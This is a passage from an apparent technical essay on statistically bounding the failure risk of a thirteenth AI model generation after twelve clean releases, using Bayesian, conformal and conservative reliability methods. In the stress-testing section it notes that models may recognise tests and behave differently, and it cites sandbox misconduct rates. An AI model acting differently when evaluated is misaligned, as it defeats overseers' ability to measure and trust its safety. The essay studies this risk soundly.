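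Littlewood and Wright showed that, when each product in a family is either perfect or flawed, the record of earlier products and the tests of a new one each multiply the odds that the new one is flawed by a separate factor. Suppose that twelve clean generations have left a 1/14 chance that the thirteenth is flawed, or odds of 1 to 13. If a flawed model fails once in 10,000 requests, it has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 requests without a failure. A clean test then lowers the odds to 1 to 260, a chance of about 0.4%. If a flawed model fails only once in ten million requests, it passes the same test 99.7% of the time, and the chance that the thirteenth is flawed stays at 7.1%. Such a flaw would cause about a hundred failures in the model's first billion requests.

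## When generations drift or inherit flaws

A forecast based on one mark per release can still be reliable when generations vary randomly. It is much less reliable if p changes steadily from release to release, or if every generation has a flaw that only shows up in a more capable model. In both cases, a clean record can precede a model that is very likely to fail.

### A failure probability that doubles

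Suppose that p is 0.01% for the first generation and doubles with each release. It passes 1% at the eighth generation and reaches 20.5% at the twelfth and 41% at the thirteenth. The chance of twelve clean releases is

(1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.0004) × … × (1 − 0.2048) ≈ 64%.

The twelve failure probabilities average 3.4%, so the exact bound of 22.1% on their average holds easily. But the thirteenth model's failure probability is almost twice that bound and nearly six times Laplace's estimate of 7.1%. Most of the record contains little information about the trend, because the first nine releases had a 95% chance of all being clean. Only the last three were much of a test of the developer's process.

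If the order is reversed, p starts at 20.5% and halves with each release. The chance of a clean record is still 64%, but the thirteenth model has a failure probability of 0.005%. The two cases produce the same record with the same probability, yet the thirteenth model's risk differs between them by a factor of about 8,000.

Someone who knows how fast p changes, but not how high it is, can still calculate a bound on the thirteenth generation's p. As before, they set the chance of twelve clean releases equal to 5%, but they use the assumed trend to express each generation's p in terms of the thirteenth's.

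| Change in p per generation | 95% upper bound on the thirteenth model's p |
|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 3.6% |
| Falls by 10% | 10.2% |
| None | 22.1% |
| Rises by 10% | 38.3% |
| Rises by 20% | 56.7% |
| Rises by 50% | None |
| Doubles | None |

For the two fastest rises, the record does not rule out a thirteenth model that is certain to fail. If p reaches 100% at the thirteenth generation, the first twelve are all clean 7% of the time when p rises by half each generation, and 29% of the time when it doubles. People usually disagree about the trend itself, and a clean record cannot settle that disagreement.

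### A flaw that appears late

Suppose a developer's data or methods may have given every generation the same flaw. The flaw causes a failure only above some level of capability, which the thirteenth model will be the first to reach. Someone who gave this hypothesis a 10% probability before the first release should still give it 10% after twelve clean releases. Those twelve releases were certain to be clean whether or not the flaw existed, so Bayes' theorem leaves the probability unchanged.

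The record is much more informative about an ordinary unreliable process. Suppose the person instead gave 10% to a constant p of 0.2 and 90% to a process that never fails. A constant p of 0.2 produces twelve clean releases only 6.9% of the time, so its probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.069) ÷ (0.1 × 0.069 + 0.9) ≈ 0.8%.

Not knowing where the threshold lies helps only a little. Suppose the flaw has a 10% chance of existing and, if it exists, is equally likely to appear first at any of 24 generations. Twelve clean releases then lower the probability that it exists to 5.3%. But the chance that the next release reveals it rises slightly, from 0.42% for the first release to 0.44% for the thirteenth, because fewer generations remain where it could first appear.

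### Giving old generations less weight

A natural response to drift is to give old generations less weight. Medical statisticians do this when they combine an old trial with a new one. They usually use the power prior, which *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines as the likelihood of the old data raised to a power between 0 and 1, multiplied by an initial prior. For twelve clean releases the likelihood is (1 − p)¹², and raising it to the power a gives (1 − p)¹²ᵃ, so the record counts as 12a clean releases. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* likewise describes the power as the share of the old trial's patients added to the new trial.

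*Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* starts from a uniform prior and compares giving the older evidence full, half and no weight. With the same prior, if twelve releases have not failed and their record gets weight *a*, the chance that the thirteenth fails is 1/(2 + 12*a*). That is 7.1% at full weight, 12.5% at half weight and 50% at no weight.

The weight can also decline with age. If the twelfth release counts as 0.8 of a trial, the eleventh as 0.64 and so on, the whole record counts as 3.7 releases, and the estimate is 17.5%. If the weights start at one half and halve each time, the record counts as about one release however long it grows, and the estimate is 33%. For data that arrive over time, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests either a smooth decay like this or a fixed window of recent results, chosen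 with some knowledge of how fast the data drift.

Discounting assumes that old generations are less relevant, but not that they were safer. As the record's weight falls, the estimate returns to its prior value. With a uniform prior that value is 50%, which looks cautious. But someone whose initial estimate was 1% returns to 1% after discarding the entire record, even if p has risen to 41% through repeated doubling. Guarding against a worsening trend requires a prior that includes the trend.

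The weight is also hard to choose, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this difficulty the major criticism of power priors. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* interprets the weight as the expected agreement between the old and current data. An analyst can give the weight its own prior and update it according to that agreement, but before the thirteenth release there are no current data to compare.

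If evaluators have graded scores, a theorem limits the damage from drift. Twelve exchangeable scores support a promise that the thirteenth model will do no worse than the worst so far, with a probability of at least 12/13, or 92%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, showed how much of such a guarantee can be lost when the data are not exchangeable. If wᵢ is the weight on the i-th score, the loss is at most

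(w₁d₁ + … + w₁₂d₁₂) ÷ (1 + w₁ + … + w₁₂),

where dᵢ measures how detectable it would be if someone swapped the i-th score with the newest. More exactly, it is the largest change that the swap could make to the probability of any event.

Suppose the scores are independent, and the probability of any event changes by up to one percentage point for each generation between two models. With equal weights, the guarantee falls from 92% to 81%. With weights that decline by 20% per generation, it falls to 73%, because down-weighting discards evidence that is still good. If the drift is up to five points per generation, declining weights give the higher guarantee, 51% compared with 45% for equal weights. The prediction is the same in every case, and only its guaranteed probability changes. The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the scores, and the user has to assume that the drift is small, since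 twelve scores are far too few to measure it.

### Mixing a pooled and an unpooled model

One can assign a probability that the new model is unrelated to the old generations, instead of giving every old generation less weight. Medical researchers use this kind of mixture model in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients whose diseases share a genetic feature. In a model that Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed, each group has some probability π of being exchangeable with the others, in which case its estimate draws on their data as well as its own. Otherwise, its estimate uses only its own data. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* reports the advice to set π at one half, because researchers rarely have strong prior information about exchangeability.

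For a thirteenth generation, the mixture gives a failure probability of

π × 1/14 + (1 − π) × q,

where q is the probability one would give the new model if it had no predecessors. With π at one half and q at 50%, the result is 28.6%. Of this, 25 percentage points come from the possibility that the new model stands alone, and even an endless clean record would not remove them. With q at 5%, the mixture gives 6.1%, slightly less than Laplace's rule.

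In a trial, outcomes from the new group's own patients soon show whether it resembles the others. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* describes how the prior and the data together shift weight between the two parts of the mixture. The nearest medical parallel to a new model generation is a group that joins a trial already under way, the subject of *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing*, but such a group supplies many outcomes and a generation supplies only one. The twelve old releases cannot change π for the thirteenth, because they were equally probable whether or not the thirteenth would resemble them. If the thirteenth turns out clean, π rises from 50% to 65% when q is 50%, and by less when q is lower. Before its release, the answer depends on π and q, which a defender and a critic of the developer would disagree about.

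### Weighted exchangeability

Someone who has a definite view of the trend can build it into the judgement of symmetry. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, call a sequence weighted exchangeable if its probability has the form

λ₁(x₁) × λ₂(x₂) × … × λₙ(xₙ) × g(x₁, …, xₙ),

where xᵢ is the i-th outcome, each λᵢ is a known weight function, and g does not depend on the order of the outcomes. Dividing out the weights leaves an exchangeable sequence. For releases that either fail or stay clean, only the ratio θᵢ = λᵢ(failure)/λᵢ(clean) matters. It states how many times higher the odds of failure are for generation i than for some reference generation.

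The ratios determine r, the chance that a lone failure among thirteen would fall on the newest model:

r = θ₁₃ ÷ (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₃).

If the odds of failure double with each generation, r is 4,096/8,191, or about one half. Someone who initially thought no failures and exactly one failure equally likely would then put the chance that the thirteenth model fails after twelve clean ones at 33%, compared with 7.1% under ordinary exchangeability. If the odds rise by only 10% per generation, r is 12.8% and that chance is 11.3%.

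Unlike discounting, this repair uses every old release and moves the estimate in the right direction, but it requires knowing the weights.

De Finetti's theorem has a weighted version, in which the generations share one unknown level of risk that the weights then adjust, but it does not always hold. For binary outcomes, the statistician Steffen Lauritzen showed in 1988 that it holds if and only if a sum of fractions, one for each generation, is infinite. Each fraction is the smaller of λᵢ(failure) and λᵢ(clean) divided by the larger. When the odds double with each generation, the fractions are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so the theorem fails. It also fails for any other constant percentage rise, even 1% per generation.

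Barber and colleagues illustrate the problem with weights that halve each time. In their example, an endless line is certain to contain exactly one failure, at the first position with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, and so on. This line is weighted exchangeable, but no mixture of independent trials can guarantee exactly one failure. Tang (2023), in *Finite and Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences*, bounds the error from using such a mixture for lines of limited length. The bound loosens as the weights spread out. For thirteen generations whose odds of failure rise by 10% each time, it is about 55 times looser than with no drift.

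### Doubts about independence

All these repairs require numbers that few people could defend in detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of a prior that the evidence supports and accepts the worst case consistent with them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied it to doubts about independence. In their model, every trial has the same failure probability p, but a failure is followed by another failure with probability f. Independence is the case where f equals p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is

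(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − f)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 20%, the chance of twelve clean trials is 6.9% when the trials are independent and 25% when f is 60%. When f is 100%, the chance is 80% for any number of trials, because a line that starts clean stays clean.

Salako and Zhao considered a nuclear plant's safety system that should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They gave three imaginary assessors different priors, each with a 5% probability that successive results were positively dependent and 5% that they were negatively dependent. Under full independence, each assessor's confidence that the system met the target would approach certainty as clean tests accumulated. In the worst case these doubts allowed, it rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. The doubt about positive dependence caused the fall, and the doubt about negative dependence made no visible difference.

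Their theorem also works for twelve releases. With a uniform prior on p and a 5% probability of positive dependence, twelve clean releases give 64% confidence in the worst case that p is at most 20%, compared with 94.5% under independence. The worst-case figure peaks at 67% after eight clean releases and would drop to 34% after fifty. The worst prior puts the 5% on values of p just above the limit, combined with complete dependence. A line of that kind stays clean more than two thirds of the time however long it grows, while under independence, for any p above zero, a clean record becomes less likely with each release.

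Under complete dependence, p is the chance that the whole line would turn out bad, and one clean release rules that out. The next release is then safe even if p was high. Low confidence in p is a reason to worry about the thirteenth model only if something, such as a new training method, might end the dependence and expose that model to p again. The statistical model also does not cover drift, because, as Salako and Zhao note, it cannot represent updates that add or remove faults.

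In a longer companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with some failures. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence against complete dependence. They also found that if an assessor has too little confidence before testing begins, good results eventually reduce that confidence further.

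### Worst-case predictions

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) kept the assumption of independent trials and calculated the worst-case prediction about future trials. Their assessor divides the possible values of p into ranges and states only the probability of each range. In one example, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. Assessors who state the same prior only as probabilities for three ranges need between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divide the ranges.

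Their formula for records without failures gives the worst-case chance that a thirteenth release fails after twelve that didn't. Suppose someone divides the values of p into ten equal ranges and gives each a 10% probability, as the uniform prior does, but assumes nothing about how the probability is spread within each range. The worst-case chance is then 14%, about twice Laplace's figure. With only two equal ranges, it is 51%. Laplace's 7.1% is therefore low largely because of the exact shape of the uniform prior, particularly near zero, and nobody has evidence for that shape.

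A more optimistic statement can do better with less detail. If an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 1% and says nothing else, the worst-case chance of failure before any release is 10.9%. Twelve clean releases reduce it to 1.3%. But one failure in the record would raise it to 100%, because the assessor has not excluded the possibility that p is either zero or nearly one, and a failure rules out zero. Salako and Muhammad point out that an assessor needs at least three ranges to avoid this.

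These worst cases cover every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but they assume that every generation has the same p. A developer who reports the most pessimistic of these figures could still be far too optimistic about a line whose failure probability doubles.

### A replacement believed to be no worse

Engineers often argue that a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. American regulators clear some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that changes leave a system "globally at least equivalent" in safety. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how much assurance such a belief provides. They expressed the belief as a probability c that the new system's p is no higher than the old system's.

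If the old system's failure probability is known to be p_A, the new system's expected failure probability is at most

1 − c(1 − p_A).

In the worst case, the new system performs only as well as the old one with probability c and otherwise always fails. So even complete confidence in the new system gives a figure no better than the old system's.

In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case estimate of the new system's failure rate is 11.1% before any tests. It drops to 0.5% after ten tests without a failure and 0.104% after a thousand, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor never said that the old system might be better than that.

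The same reasoning can be applied to the twelve releases. Assume that they shared one unknown p with a uniform prior, and that c is the probability that the thirteenth model's p is no higher. In the worst case, the new model equals the old ones with probability c and is certain to fail otherwise, and those certain failures coincide with the lowest values of the old p. The chance that the thirteenth model fails is then

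1 − (13/14) × c^(14/13).

| Confidence that the thirteenth model is no worse (c) | Worst-case chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1% |
| 99% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 56.0% |

If we are less than about 99% sure that the new model is no worse, our doubt adds more than one percentage point to Laplace's figure. To keep the worst case under 10%, we must be at least 97% sure.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that seems cautious but is optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution of p as the prior for the new one, then update it with tests of the new one. In one example, the old system's average failure probability is about one in 1,000, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut gives an estimate of 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands, but the worst case is 2.6. The estimate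 can be too low because, even if the new system is no worse, its p may be concentrated at a moderately bad value that takes many failure-free tests to rule out.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) found in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that more evidence about the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old generations' p was at most 1% and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. By their formula, the worst-case confidence that the new model's p is at most 20% starts at 80% and rises to 87% after twelve clean old releases, but falls to 75% after a hundred. It falls because a very long clean record suggests that the old generations were nearly perfect, and the assessor's assumptions don't rule out a new model that is much worse than that.

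### Evidence that a more capable model is no worse

The conclusion then depends on whether anything could justify a high value of c. Salako and colleagues describe six situations in which engineers claim an improvement, and each applies only partly to AI models.

The argument closest to a proof applies when engineers leave a system unchanged and add an independent monitor that can stop it. Unless the monitor itself causes failures, the new arrangement fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too, so its p cannot be higher, whatever the old p was. A developer can argue this way when it adds monitoring to an existing model, but not when it trains a new one. The new model may fail on requests that its predecessor handled well, and people will give it tasks that they never gave the predecessor.

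Evidence from better development methods and repairs of known faults applies to new generations, since developers train each model against misconduct they have found in earlier ones. But this evidence is mostly about the process, and a good process occasionally produces a bad product. Repairs also sometimes introduce new faults. Littlewood and colleagues suggest one could at least assume that repairs help more often than they harm, and set c at 50%. For the thirteenth release, that gives a useless worst case of 56%.

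Stress tests can support a stronger claim. If a test has a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary use does, and a system fails on each kind of case as often in the test as in use, its overall failure rate in use cannot exceed its rate in the test. Simulations that tempt a model to misbehave are tests of this kind. The second condition does not hold if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, as recent models may. The test must also include the kinds of task that only the new model can do.

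Engineers sometimes argue instead that a system is moving to a less demanding environment. Littlewood and colleagues warn about this argument using the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in the mistaken belief that the new environment was no more demanding. New AI models usually move to more demanding environments anyway, with longer tasks and wider access.

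There is still a serious case for improvement. A more capable model may commit fewer of the failures that come from misunderstanding or carelessness, and training against misconduct may also work. For rare failures, p is roughly the number of opportunities, multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves at each and the chance that misbehaviour then causes the defined harm. If a new generation gets twice the opportunities and its misbehaviour is twice as likely to cause harm, p stays level if the chance of misbehaviour falls by three quarters. Measured sandbox misconduct fell much further, about twelvefold, between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the same reduction held in real use, it could offset a twelvefold rise in the product of the other two factors.

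A developer might also estimate c from its own history. Twelve releases include eleven steps from one model to the next. If measured misconduct fell at every step, Laplace's rule would put the chance of another fall at 12/13, or 92%, and the worst-case chance that the thirteenth model fails would be 14.8%, still twice the figure from simple pooling. This estimate also treats a fall in measured misconduct as a fall in p, which Anthropic did not do when it assessed Mythos Preview.

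Tests of the new model can strengthen the claim directly. Littlewood and colleagues proved that failure-free tests never lower the probability that the new system is no worse than the old, because a better system is more likely to pass them. If the new model is more capable, the tests have to cover the new capability. Otherwise they would miss a flaw that only this capability reveals, just as it went unnoticed in the twelve earlier releases.
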